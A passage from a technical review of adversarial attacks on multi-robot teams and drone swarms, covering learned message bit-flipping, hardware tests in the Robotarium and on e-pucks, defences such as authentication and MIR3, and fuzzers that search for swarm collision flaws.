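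The flipping formula also mattered. When the network generated the new message directly instead of choosing which bits to flip, it changed 39% of the bits in predator-capture-prey and did no more harm per bit than random flipping. With the formula, it changed 7.5%, or between three and four of the 48 bits.

The attack also worked after the victims changed a little. When Wu and colleagues froze the attacker and trained its victims for another 10,000 episodes, the attack became only slightly weaker. A minor update to a team's controllers would therefore probably not protect it from an attacker who had studied the old ones.

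Collecting the recordings could be harder. The surrogates' errors levelled off before 5,000 training episodes of 100 steps each. If every episode needed fresh recordings, an attacker would have to eavesdrop on the whole team, including everything the robots observe, for up to half a million steps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the targets might notice.

### Three episodes on real robots

Wu and colleagues ran their hardware test in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where researchers from anywhere can upload programs to run on real robots. The testbed they describe measures 130 by 90 centimetres and matches the prototype that Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Robotarium*. An overhead camera tracks the positions of its robots, tiny two-wheeled machines called GRITSBots. In one of the first outside experiments there, five robots gathered despite a sixth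 that tried to stop them. The five followed a hand-written rule designed to tolerate such a robot.

Wu and colleagues compared the learned attack with random flipping on all three tasks, using the same number of flips per episode and averaging over three episodes. The results below come from their summary, except for one added row that averages the figures they list separately for each predator.

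| Task (hardware) | Reward, learned attack | Reward, random flips | Collisions, learned attack | Collisions, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Predator-prey, as printed | −0.71 | +0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Predator-prey, averaged from the four robots | −0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The printed predator-prey figures for the learned attack are identical to those for predator-capture-prey, including the standard deviations. This must be a copying error, because the four predators' rewards range from −0.71 to −0.81 and all four recorded little or no contact. The sign of the +0.02 also looks wrong. These two errors lower the attack's lead over random flips from 0.76 in the corrected row to 0.73 as printed.

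The Robotarium forbids contact, so Wu and colleagues recorded the robots' paths, drew a circle around each robot afterwards and counted a collision whenever two circles overlapped. The figures appear to be shares of time steps, so 0.29 would mean that a capture robot was in "contact" with the prey 29% of the time. The standard deviations support this reading. A yes-or-no event with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.47 for $p = 0.34$, the same value printed beside 0.34 for the listener.

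The printed deviations therefore describe how much contact varied from moment to moment, not how much it varied between episodes. The steps within an episode can't count as independent trials either, since a robot that is near the prey now will usually still be near it a moment later. This leaves a sample of three attacked episodes and three random ones per task. Even if all three attacked episodes in a task were worse than all three random ones, chance alone would produce that split once in 20 tries. The evidence is stronger across the three tasks because the results agree in direction, and contact fell to zero or nearly zero in two of them. It is quite safe to conclude that learned flips did more harm than random ones on these robots, but how much more is much less certain.

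The Robotarium's safety software could also have affected the comparison. Pickem and colleagues explain that, by default, it keeps every pair of robots at least a distance $D_s$ apart. When a program's commands would lead to a crash, the server replaces them with the closest set of commands that wouldn't. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the software was on. If it was, it would have held back robots that were about to reach the prey but not those the attack had sent elsewhere, so the measured lead in the two predator tasks would probably be too small.

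### Where the 201% comes from

The introduction reports that the attack reduced reward by 465% in simulation and 201% in the Robotarium, averaged over all three tasks. The abstract states that the attack "reduces reward by 201%" compared with the baseline, then adds that it also gave favourable results on real robots, so a reader would naturally take 201% for a simulation result.

The 201% average is consistent with the printed hardware results for two tasks, but not for all three. In predator-capture-prey, the reward fell from −0.18 to −0.71, a drop of 294% ($0.53 / 0.18$). In speaker-listener, it fell from −0.21 to −0.43, a drop of 105%. The mean of those two drops is just under 200%, and rounding could explain the difference from 201%. Predator-prey can't be part of the average, because its baseline reward is so close to zero that the same calculation gives about 3,700% or 3,800%, depending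 on which figures are used.

Even the 294% means little, because a percentage change needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Wu and colleagues define the hardware reward as the distance between a robot and its target, evidently with a minus sign. But one of the predators averaged +0.01 under random flipping, and minus a distance can never be positive. The reward in that task must include something else, perhaps a bonus for contact, and the reward in predator-capture-prey may also include it. Adding 1 to every reward in predator-capture-prey would leave the size of the drop unchanged, but the score would then fall from 0.82 to 0.29, a reduction of 65%.

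Speaker-listener is the exception, because its result is easy to picture without a headline percentage if the reward is simply minus the distance to the goal, as the figures allow. In that case, the listener was on average about twice as far from the right colour under the learned attack as under random flips. The drop in contact with the prey from 29% of the time to 5% in predator-capture-prey is just as clear.

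### Whether any message crossed the air

In the Robotarium design that Pickem and colleagues describe, a visitor's program ran on a central server, which calculated each robot's speed and sent it to the robot. An attack on communication between robots therefore need not target radio signals, even though the robots, called GRITSBots, had Wi-Fi. The robots only carried out the speeds they received. They had no distance sensors, since the server could emulate sensing from the positions tracked by the camera. Direct links between robots were technically possible, but uploaded programs did not normally use such links.

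Wu and colleagues don't explain how their messages travelled. Most likely the 16-bit messages were numbers inside one program on the server, and the attack changed them before the next line of code read them. If so, the experiment tested whether real robots go astray when their controllers receive altered messages, but not whether anyone could intercept the messages, read all the robots' observations at the same moment and deliver altered versions in time. Those steps would be the difficult part for an outsider, but they are easy when everything runs on a shared server.

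The Robotarium tested how the victims react to altered messages, which is the main factor in whether message tampering succeeds on hardware, so the lack of a real radio link matters less. Such a link would still add delays and lost packets, which could interfere with both the attacker and the team.

### The missing run without an attack

As in the e-puck experiment, the published hardware results include no run without an attack, so the attack effect and the transfer ratio are unknown. The random-flip baseline is much more useful here, however, because random flips are nearly harmless in some of the tasks. In simulated predator-prey they made almost no difference. If they were equally harmless on the robots, the random runs are a fair substitute for clean ones, and the learned attack reduced the predators' reward by about 0.76 and eliminated their contact with the prey. In speaker-listener,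 random flips already did considerable damage in simulation, so comparing the learned attack with them understates its full effect.

Collisions can be used to compare simulation and hardware roughly. In speaker-listener, the attack flipped only one or two bits on average, so the simulated scores in the table are drops divided by 3. Multiplying them by 3 shows that the learned attack removed contact from about 94 steps of a 100-step episode and random flips from about 41, which gives the learned attack a lead of 53 steps. On hardware, its lead was 34 steps per 100. The same calculation for predator-capture-prey, with 3.6 flips, gives a lead of about 13 steps in simulation, compared with 24 on hardware. These estimates assume that the robots faced attackers with about the same number of flips as the best simulated ones, and three episodes are too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference.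 Still, the lead was larger on hardware in predator-capture-prey, which one would not expect if hardware generally weakened the attack.

The clean simulation score is not a reliable substitute for the missing hardware run, because a team's score can differ widely between the Robotarium's simulator and its robots. The simulator does reproduce a single robot well. In a test by Pickem and colleagues, a real robot's path lay on average 5 millimetres from the simulated one, although their measure compares only the shape of the paths, not their timing. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams in simulation and ran them on the Robotarium with no attacker present, five times for each combination of task and training method. In their version of predator-prey, the average return fell from 44 in simulation to 14 on the robots for teams trained with one method, and rose from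 4 to 36 for teams trained with another.

The standard errors are as large as 17 points, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but Jain and colleagues' explanation is convincing. A small difference in a predator's position can make the prey run another way, after which the real and simulated chases have little in common. Their tasks with mostly static surroundings transferred much better. If the only clean score comes from a simulator, an attack that appears to lower a predator team's score by 30 points on hardware could therefore be having no effect.

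### A parity bit and a secret key

Wu and colleagues suggest that a team could defend itself with a parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. The receiver can detect a single flipped bit because the count no longer matches the parity bit, but a second flip makes it match again. In the worked example, the message 1011 has three 1s and its altered version 0010 has one. Both counts are odd, so the altered message passes the check.

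The attack in speaker-listener flipped so few bits that many of its messages probably contained a single flip, which a parity bit would have caught. But that attack didn't account for any check. Parity is a defence against noise, which doesn't adapt, and an attack that did adapt could evade it by flipping an even number of bits or by flipping the parity bit as well. This would take at most one extra flip per message.

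Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* that packets on real radio links normally carry an error-detecting code, and that receivers discard packets that fail the check. Such a code catches far more accidental errors than a single parity bit. Like parity, though, it doesn't protect against an attacker, because anyone who alters a message can recalculate the code to match.

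Another option is to make flips less damaging. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) proposes that a receiver replace any message outside the agreed set with the nearest valid one. How well this works depends on how many bits differ between valid messages. The speaker has 16 bits to name only three colours, so an engineer could choose three messages that differ from each other in at least ten places. The listener would then recover the right colour after any four flips. The learned code had no such margin, since one or two well-chosen flips were enough to send the listener to the wrong goal. Training didn't reward a margin because no bits flipped during it. Spacing the messages makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since the attacker could still flip more bits.

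Message authentication lets robots reject altered messages, as long as their keys stay secret. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the tags. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag for an altered message. A 16-bit tag would stop all but one guess in 65,536, but it would double the length of these messages, and a longer tag would add even more. Each message also needs a counter, or the attacker could replay an old message with its valid tag.

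Authentication fails if the attacker has taken over a robot, because that robot holds a key. Hu and colleagues count this among the threats to robot teams, since a hijacked robot can send forged messages under its own legitimate identity. Authentication also makes robots discard altered messages, so an attacker on the channel can still stop the team from communicating, and a capture robot that can't see the prey needs those messages to find it. Hu and colleagues built a module that predicts what the missing messages would have contained. In simulated StarCraft battles, teams using it kept 92.1% of their normal performance when 90% of packets were lost.

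## Controllers trained to resist a hostile teammate

The group behind AMI also built a defence called MIR3, described in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They tested it in the same kind of arena, again with ten e-puck2 robots. Nine ran a defended controller, and the tenth ran an attacker trained to defeat it. An earlier version of the work, *MIR2* (2023), compared the defence with fewer rivals.

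AMI rewards an attacker for influencing its teammates. MIR3 instead trains robots to be harder to influence, without ever exposing them to an attacker.

### A penalty for reacting

A robot's history $h_t$ is everything it has observed and done so far. MIR3 estimates how much the robots' actions $a_t$ depend on their histories and subtracts a share of that from the reward:

$$r^{\text{MI}}_t = r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t), \qquad I(h;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h).$$

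Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To affect its teammates, a hostile robot that can only drive must bump into them, block their way or change what they observe. Changing what they observe has little effect if their actions depend little on their observations.

Suppose a robot sees its neighbour on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and always turns towards it. Its turns are evenly split, so the entropy of its actions, $H(a)$, is 1 bit. The history determines every turn, so the mutual information between history and action is also 1 bit. For a more cautious robot that turns towards its neighbour only three times in four, and away otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. A hostile neighbour that switches from left to right raises the chance of a right turn from 0 to 100% for the first robot, but only from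 25% to 75% for the second.

The cautious robot also takes longer to reach a loyal neighbour, because the penalty applies to every reaction, whichever robot provokes it. Training is meant to remove the reactions that bring little reward and keep the ones needed for the task.

Exact mutual information is too hard to calculate here, so a helper network estimates an upper bound by learning to predict actions from histories. The estimate is the average difference between the log-probabilities the network assigns to the action a robot took and to an action from another moment. If the history doesn't help distinguish the two actions, the average difference and the penalty are both zero.

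A separate group, Wang, Ye and Lu (2023), uses a similar term in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration* to stop agents relying too much on information about their team, so that they can cope when its membership changes.

The penalty has to stay small. In a StarCraft battle of four units against three, values of $\lambda$ up to 0.0005 made the team harder to attack and slightly better when not under attack. Above that, performance collapsed with or without an attacker, because the units could no longer use what they observed. A developer would at least notice this in ordinary testing. For the gathering task, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.00005.

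### What the bound proves

Li and colleagues describe MIR3 as "provably robust". The quantity in their proof adds the team's performance without an attack to its performance under the worst attack, averaged over which robots are hostile:

$$J(\pi) = J^0(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} J^{\phi}(\pi)\Big].$$

The label $\phi$ marks each robot as loyal or hostile, and $\pi_\alpha$ is the attacker's policy. Both parts count reward plus an entropy bonus for varied behaviour, which comes from the mathematical framework. The result is

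$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation on the right covers only runs without an attack. Training can therefore raise the right-hand side, and with it the guaranteed minimum for $J$, without simulating an attacker.

The proof assumes that agents choose actions with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward they expect. Because the attacker's reward is the opposite of the team's, its log-probabilities are the team's with the sign reversed, plus a constant. The proof then assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all possible attacks. The remaining entropies combine into the mutual information.

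The second assumption is unrealistic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and their own tests, with one or two attackers, violate it. According to the preprint's appendix, the bound can also be loose.

A more serious weakness is that one step of the proof deletes the reward under attack, which is valid only if that reward is never negative. In the gathering task it is almost always negative, assuming the reward is minus a sum of distances as in the AMI experiment. Adding a constant to every reward fixes the inequality, but the proof then counts the team's reward under attack as the lowest value possible. The mutual information comes entirely from the entropy bonuses. The bound would also hold for a team that fails completely under attack. It therefore guarantees nothing about the reward a team would earn under attack, and the case for MIR3 has to rest on the intuition and the experiments.

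### Defences that practise against an attacker

Most rival methods train the team against some form of attack. M3DDPG and ROMAX treat all of a robot's teammates as possible enemies and train it on the assumption that their actions will shift in a harmful direction. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) developed ERNIE, which trains controllers so that their behaviour changes little when an adversary disturbs them. ROM-Q instead makes one or more specific teammates hostile during training. With EIR, robots learn to recognise unreliable teammates and adapt to them.

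Training robots to treat every teammate as an enemy can make them too cautious to cooperate. According to the preprint's appendix, M3DDPG could not learn cooperative tasks when the assumed disturbance was large, so the researchers used the largest one that still allowed it to learn.

Preparing for particular attackers has a different drawback. If each of ten robots may be loyal or hostile, there are 1,023 combinations with at least one attacker, and Li and colleagues argue that training can't cover so many cases properly. The argument is good when a large team faces an unknown number of attackers, but it explains little about the hardware test, where exactly one robot is hostile and there are only ten cases.

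A better explanation, given in the appendix, is that the rival defences did well against the attackers they had trained with but failed against new attackers trained to beat the finished controllers. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner failed in much the same way. MIR3 can't become too specialised in one attacker, because it never trains with any.

In simulation, the researchers froze each defence's controller and trained new attackers against it. They made each agent the attacker in turn and repeated the training with five random seeds. MIR3 resisted attacks better than the other defences in six StarCraft tasks, simulated drone swarms and a gathering task, with no loss of normal performance.

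MIR3 also added little training time in the gathering task, where an epoch took 0.63 seconds compared with 0.61 for an undefended team, an increase of 3.28%. M3DDPG took 2.16 seconds and ROM-Q took 2.43. MIR3's increase was larger in some other tasks, reaching 54.76% in a StarCraft battle of nine units against eight. It adds no computation after training.

All the methods shared the same general training settings, which is fair in one sense but may favor some methods. Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments in simulators for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They found that better settings alone improved robustness by an average of 35%, and by 66% for methods already designed to be robust. A competing method with its own tuned settings might therefore close much of the gap. The same study found that resistance to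 one kind of disturbance often didn't carry over to another. For example, a team that tolerated errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

### Ten runs per method on real robots

The researchers moved the defended controllers and their attackers directly from simulation to the e-pucks. They ran each method ten times, using the same starting positions for all methods. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% better than the best rival's. Its robots gathered without following the attacker, whereas the attacker misled one or several robots under each of the five rival defences. The undefended team, trained with a standard algorithm called MADDPG, never gathered, and several of its robots malfunctioned.

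The recorded paths are probably the best evidence for MIR3, because they show what the attacker did to the team. The 14.29% improvement is harder to interpret. If the reward is minus the sum of the distances between all ten robots, that sum was one seventh smaller with MIR3 than with the best rival. As in the AMI test, the sum includes the hostile robot's own distances, which the loyal robots may be unable to shorten. The 14.29% could therefore understate how much better the nine loyal robots did. In a hypothetical case where the attacker's distances stay at 50, cutting the total from 70 to 60 would halve the distances among the loyal robots, from 20 to 10.

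Some of the difference between EIR and MIR3 on the robots may also come from their learning algorithms rather than from how they handle an attacker. The preprint's gathering controllers all used MADDPG, whose policies are deterministic. EIR needs policies that choose actions with some randomness, so Li and colleagues leave it out of their other MADDPG tests. The version of EIR on the robots probably used a different algorithm.

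### Why the undefended team's failure is hard to interpret

The undefended MADDPG team is the same as MIR3 with $\lambda$ set to zero. In simulation, the attacker drew most of this team away from robots that had not yet joined, which delayed the gathering. The robots that met then packed tightly together and waited for the others, but the hostile robot never came. According to the appendix, this behavior came from training, where robots stayed fixed in place once they had gathered. On hardware, the team did not achieve even this partial gathering.

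Li and colleagues blame "real-world uncertainties" such as friction, imprecise positions and imperfect motors, but a hostile robot was also in the arena. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists both noise and attacks among the reasons well-trained teams fail after deployment, and here the two occurred together. Neither the article nor the preprint's appendix describes a hardware run with ten loyal robots.

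The transfer ratio depends heavily on the missing hardware run with ten loyal robots, as some invented scores show. Suppose the undefended team scores 100 in simulation without the attack and 60 with it, then 10 on hardware with the attack. If ten loyal robots would have scored 90 on hardware, the attack lowered the score by 80 points there, compared with 40 in simulation. The transfer ratio is then 2, and real robots are much more vulnerable than simulated ones. If the ten loyal robots would have scored 15, the attack lowered the score by only 5 points and the ratio is one eighth. In that case the controller barely worked on hardware even without an attacker, and the attacker made little difference.

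In the AMI test, undefended robots trained with a different algorithm, MAPPO, formed groups on the same type of hardware despite a hostile teammate. Some learned gathering controllers can therefore work on e-pucks, although the hardware may have caused this one to fail.

MIR3 also did better than MADDPG in simulated StarCraft battles with no attacker, when the researchers added random errors to all observations or made units repeat their previous action 30% of the time. This suggests that some of its advantage on the robots came from tolerating ordinary hardware problems. However, the rival defences were only slightly better than MADDPG under those disturbances but substantially better on the robots, which suggests that the attacker caused much of the damage. Both inferences are weak, because errors in a computer game are a poor substitute for physical problems such as slipping wheels.

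The 14.29% lead has the same problem. A controller that works better with real motors will earn more reward during an attack even if it is no better at resisting the attacker. Gains of this size are possible without any defence against attacks. In *Cooperative Competitive Team Play of Real World Craft Robots* (2026), a training change meant to reduce the reality gap improved the performance of real robot cars by 20%. Ten runs without an attack for each of MIR3, the best rival and the undefended team would do much to separate the two effects.

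### Whether the attacker was still the worst case

In simulation, the MIR3 robots gathered and then chased the hostile robot around the arena, although they had not been trained to chase it. The real robots only gathered. The appendix attributes the difference to collisions, friction and inaccurate sensing and movement.

That was a good outcome for the team, but it makes the test less convincing. MIR3's attacker had learned to beat a team that chased it and was then tested against a stationary one. The best tactics against a stationary team could be quite different, and the attacker couldn't learn them because its policy was frozen.

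A team's worst-case performance is the lowest score that any attacker could force on it. If $V_{\text{hw}}$ is the team's expected score on hardware and $\pi_\alpha^{\text{sim}}$ is the attacker trained in simulation, then

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\text{hw}}(\pi, \pi_\alpha) \;\le\; V_{\text{hw}}(\pi, \pi_\alpha^{\text{sim}}).$$

The hardware runs estimate the right-hand side, so the true worst case could be lower by an unknown amount, which may differ between defences. If the attacker facing MIR3 lost more strength on hardware than those facing the other defences, attackers adapted to the real robots could change the ranking.

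The attackers may not have been the strongest possible, even in simulation. Li and colleagues call them optimal, but the argument they cite shows only that an optimal attacker exists, and reinforcement learning may not find it. They trained their attackers with Gleave and colleagues' method, which AMI had already outperformed on real e-pucks. Those e-pucks ran different controllers, so AMI might not do better against MIR3, but it is an obvious attack to try.

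Training a new attacker on physical robots would be slow. The preprint lists 10 million training steps for the gathering controllers, or at least 50,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each. If an attacker needed 50,000 one-minute episodes, the robots would have to run for about 35 days without a break.

A test that needs less computation would reuse existing attackers. The researchers trained attackers against each of their seven controllers, so they could run every team against an attacker from each set and report the team's worst average score. With ten runs per pairing, that would take 490 runs instead of 70. It still wouldn't establish the worst case, but it would at least test MIR3 against attackers that weren't trained for a chase.

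## Attacks on drone swarms found by automated search

Fuzzing is another way to look for a swarm's worst case. In software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program thousands of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. For a swarm, the altered input is some form of interference, such as a false position for one drone or an outside drone flying nearby, and the resulting failure may be a drone crash. The search runs in simulation, and researchers sometimes test a few of the failures it finds on real drones.

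### How the search works

In each round, the fuzzer simulates a mission with some interference, scores the result and changes the interference. Swarm fuzzers base the score on the drones' movements. Ordinary fuzzers score an input by how much of the program's code it runs. Jung and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for swarms because a swarm controller repeats the same loop, so a few tests run nearly all of its code whether the drones fly safely or not.

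A natural score is the safety margin. If $d(t)$ is the distance between two drones at time $t$ and $d_s$ is the smallest safe distance, the margin for the whole mission is

$$m = \min_t \big[d(t) - d_s\big].$$

Suppose the safe distance is 20 cm and the drones never come closer than 60 cm, so the margin is 40 cm. If a small change to the interference lowers the margin to 25 cm, the fuzzer keeps the change and tries variations on it. A negative margin means the drones came too close. The margin can therefore guide the search even while every mission still succeeds. Researchers often write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay at least 20 cm apart", because software can turn each statement into such a margin.

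In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) presented Raven, a tool that combines temporal logic with randomised search to look for false position data that defeats collision avoidance. They tested it on ORCA, which uses hand-written geometric rules, and on GLAS, which is partly a trained neural network. The other fuzzers discussed below tested only hand-written controllers.

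### How ORCA and GLAS avoid collisions

ORCA stands for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. Jur van den Berg and co-authors introduced it in 2009. Take two robots A and B, with $\mathbf{p}$ the position of B relative to A, $\mathbf{v}$ the velocity of A minus that of B, and $r$ the sum of their radii. They are on course to collide within a time $\tau$ if

$$\lVert \mathbf{p} - t\mathbf{v} \rVert < r \quad \text{for some } t \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } \tau.$$

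In that case, A's controller finds the smallest change $\mathbf{u}$ in the relative velocity that would prevent the collision, and A makes half of it. Its new velocity must satisfy

$$\big(\mathbf{v}_A^{\text{new}} - (\mathbf{v}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u})\big) \cdot \mathbf{n} \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction of $\mathbf{u}$. Each neighbour adds an inequality like this one, and the robot picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that satisfies them all. The robots don't have to negotiate, because B runs the same rule and makes the other half of the change.

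A wrong position can undo this arrangement. In an invented example, robot A flies east and robot B flies west toward it, each at 1 metre per second. They are 4 metres apart, with B's path 10 cm north of A's, and their radii add up to 50 cm. To pass safely, they need to change their relative velocity by about 0.2 metres per second, so A shifts south and B shifts north, each at 0.1 metres per second. Suppose A's controller receives a position for B that is 20 cm too far south. B then appears to be south of A's path, so A shifts north. B also shifts north, so the two changes cancel out and the robots stay on a collision course.

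If the next measurement is correct, both robots recalculate with nearly two seconds to spare. A single false reading should therefore do the most harm when the robots have little time left to recover.

Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020) introduced GLAS. They used a central planner, which sees every robot and obstacle, to compute about 200,000 demonstrations with 4, 8 or 16 robots. They then removed everything that a robot couldn't observe locally and trained a network to reproduce the planner's actions from what remained. The resulting rule is still learned, but by imitation rather than the trial and error of MARL.

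Because a network alone doesn't guarantee safety, GLAS blends its output with that of a safety module:

$$u = \alpha\,\pi(o) + (1-\alpha)\,b(o).$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\pi$ is the network, $b$ is the safety module and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Rivière and colleagues derived the module by hand. For robots whose velocity can be set directly, it moves them in the direction that most quickly reduces

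$$\psi = -\sum_j \log h_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{d_j - r_{\text{safe}}}{r_{\text{sense}} - r_{\text{safe}}},$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point of neighbour or obstacle $j$, $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the robot's own radius and $r_{\text{sense}}$ is its sensing range. The value of $h_j$ falls from 1 at the edge of the sensing range to 0 at contact, so $\psi$, and with it the push away from the neighbour, grows without limit as the gap closes. The network has almost full control until some $h_j$ drops below a threshold, and then the safety module gains weight. Rivière and colleagues prove that $\psi$ stays finite, which means that the robots never touch.

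In simulation, GLAS had a success rate about 20% higher than ORCA's across a wide range of conditions. ORCA robots tended to get stuck behind obstacles. When Rivière and colleagues replaced the network with a simple pull towards the goal and kept the safety module, the robots did about as well as under ORCA. The network thus mainly improves the routes, and the hand-derived safety module provides the guarantee against collisions. GLAS also worked on up to 12 small Crazyflie quadrotors in tests without an attacker.

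The proof assumes that the robots start far enough apart and that every observation is exact. Suppose the safety module takes over at a distance of 30 cm and a neighbour is really 25 cm away. If the measurement is 10 cm too large, the measured distance is 35 cm and the network stays in control. The guarantee then holds for the reported positions but not for the actual ones.

### A single false position

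Raven searches for attacks that need few false data injections and small displacements. Yeke and colleagues also look for "stealthy" attacks, which stay within the sensors' normal noise and remain consistent over space and time. A monitor that only checks for implausible jumps would probably miss them.

The main finding is that a single injection can push robots off course or even make them collide. This is worrying because the algorithms are designed to prevent collisions, and it suggests that they sometimes have no time to recover from one error. The abstract mentions five design flaws in the two algorithms and some countermeasures, but doesn't list either.

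ORCA and GLAS, in the forms described above, have a design weakness because they calculate safe movements from reported positions without allowing for errors. A developer could allow for errors by treating every robot as larger than it is. In the GLAS example, an extra 10 cm would activate the safety module in time. In the ORCA example, it would make the robots react earlier, but they could still turn the same way. Larger margins also prevent robots from flying through narrow gaps that they could otherwise use. An attack that stays within sensor noise is by definition no larger than ordinary errors, so a swarm that it can crash might also crash without an attacker, though ordinary errors would rarely occur at the worst moment.

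Yeke and colleagues ran Raven on a numerical simulator, a high-fidelity simulator and Crazyflie drones. This is a better design for studying transfer than a single simulator and a set of robots, because it splits the transfer ratio in two:

$$\frac{E_{\text{hardware}}}{E_{\text{numerical}}} = \frac{E_{\text{high-fidelity}}}{E_{\text{numerical}}} \times \frac{E_{\text{hardware}}}{E_{\text{high-fidelity}}}.$$

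As an invented example, suppose an attack adds 40 collisions per 100 missions in the numerical simulator, 32 in the high-fidelity one and 16 on real drones. The attack keeps 80% of its effect between the two simulators and 50% between the high-fidelity simulator and real drones, or 40% overall, so most of the loss comes from something that even the better simulator leaves out. The abstract reports its finding for the three testbeds together and gives no collision rates, so on its own it doesn't establish that a single false position made real drones collide.

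### Finding out what a drone reacted to

Jung and colleagues' fuzzer, SwarmFlawFinder, searches for failures that an outside drone can cause. It varies where the attack drone starts and which of four simple behaviours the drone follows, such as chasing one victim or flying between two. The search is guided by what they call the degree of causal contribution, which describes what each victim was reacting to, rather than by a safety margin.

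As well as comparing runs with and without the attack drone, the fuzzer removes each obstacle and teammate in turn, a counterfactual test of what influenced the victim. If $P$ is the victim's position in the full run and $P_{-i}$ is its position without object $i$, that object's share is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert P - P_{-i}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert P - P_{-j}\rVert}.$$

Suppose the leader of a swarm would be 6 cm from its present position without the attack drone, 3 cm from it without a moving obstacle and 1 cm from it without one of its teammates. Their shares of the total are then 60%, 30% and 10%. The fuzzer calculates these shares throughout the mission and compares the resulting profile with those of earlier tests. If the profile is new, the next test changes the interference only slightly, to explore similar cases. If it resembles an earlier one, the next test is very different.

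The shares don't show the size of the reaction. Displacements of 6, 3 and 1 metres would give the same profile as 6, 3 and 1 centimetres, so the measure doesn't show how close a drone came to crashing. The fuzzer uses it to steer the search towards new kinds of behaviour, and checks separately whether a mission failed. A mission fails if a victim hits an obstacle or another victim, or if the swarm takes more than about twice its normal time. Direct hits by the attack drone don't count as failures.

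Guiding the search this way helped. SwarmFlawFinder found 42 distinct flaws in 24 hours of testing on each of four algorithms, while a version without the measure found 23. Jung and colleagues then confined the unguided version to the area SwarmFlawFinder had explored, and it found 33. The nine it still missed depended on subtle timing, because the attack drone had to approach from a particular place as the swarm turned.

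### Flaws in hand-written swarms

The four algorithms were all hand-written, and the simulated swarms had 4 to 15 drones. Jung and colleagues started from 46 algorithms with available source code, but only 26 ran, and most of those lacked cooperation between drones or had no way to add an outside object. The sample is therefore small and consists of research code, although the developers of all four algorithms confirmed the flaws. The search produced 4,684 failed missions, which the researchers reduced to the 42 flaws and traced to 15 root causes.

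Many of the causes were ordinary oversights. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader had no code for avoiding its followers, because the developers assumed it would always fly ahead of them. The program also measured the swarm's progress by the drones' average position, so the leader could fly on while one follower was stuck behind a wall. In a search program, the swarm could assign a task to a crashed drone and wait forever for it to finish.

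Most of these faults took only a few lines of code or a changed setting to fix, and the developers agreed with the fixes for 34 of the 42. Combining fixes was harder, because two of the fixes for Adaptive Swarm sometimes left the swarm stuck when used together. One made the drones wait for stragglers, and the other made them avoid obstacles more strongly. The combined fixes still cut the number of failed missions in the search from 1,554 to 104, and after some tuning another 24-hour search found no failures. The fixes added overhead of 2.2% for one algorithm to 11.4% for Adaptive Swarm.

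Hand-written controllers can be attacked even though people can read them, but their failures are easier to fix once found, because an engineer can often identify the missing rule and add it. Developers can't fix a neural network this way. They would have to put a safety module around it or retrain it, and retraining may leave it open to new attacks, as it did with Gleave and colleagues' runner.

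### Three failures reproduced with real drones

Jung and colleagues reproduced three of the Adaptive Swarm failures in their laboratory, each with four victim drones and one attack drone. In the first, the attack drone disturbed the leader, which flew into a moving obstacle. Strings tied the victims to a shared load, so the whole swarm crashed to the ground. In the second, the leader backed away from the attack drone and pushed a follower into a wall. In the third, no drone crashed, but a follower fleeing the attack drone blocked a teammate, leaving it stuck behind a wall, and the mission stalled.

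These flights were meant to show that the flaws also exist outside the simulator. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* (Jung, 2024) likewise describes the physical experiments as a test of whether the work applies in the real world. The flights are convincing evidence that the flaws are real, because three quite different failures carried over. But the researchers selected these three from failures already found in simulation, and they don't report how often they repeated each flight or whether any other failures didn't reproduce. The flights therefore don't provide an attack effect or a transfer ratio.

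Some of these failures should transfer to real drones more easily than others. A leader with no code for avoiding its followers will lack that code in flight too, however inaccurate the simulator is. Flaws that depend on subtle timing are less certain to carry over, since a small delay on a real drone could prevent the failure.

### A stronger search with fewer limits

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses safety margins. It scores the swarm on five rules, which cover distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress towards the goal. The fuzzer estimates which drone has the most influence on the others, simulates several nearby positions for an attack drone and picks the one that lowers the swarm's score most. It repeats this throughout the mission, whereas SwarmFlawFinder chooses a behaviour at the start and keeps it.

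Zhou and colleagues compared the two fuzzers over 2,000 simulated missions for each algorithm. They also ran 50 missions without an attack, which gives a baseline score that several hardware experiments lack.

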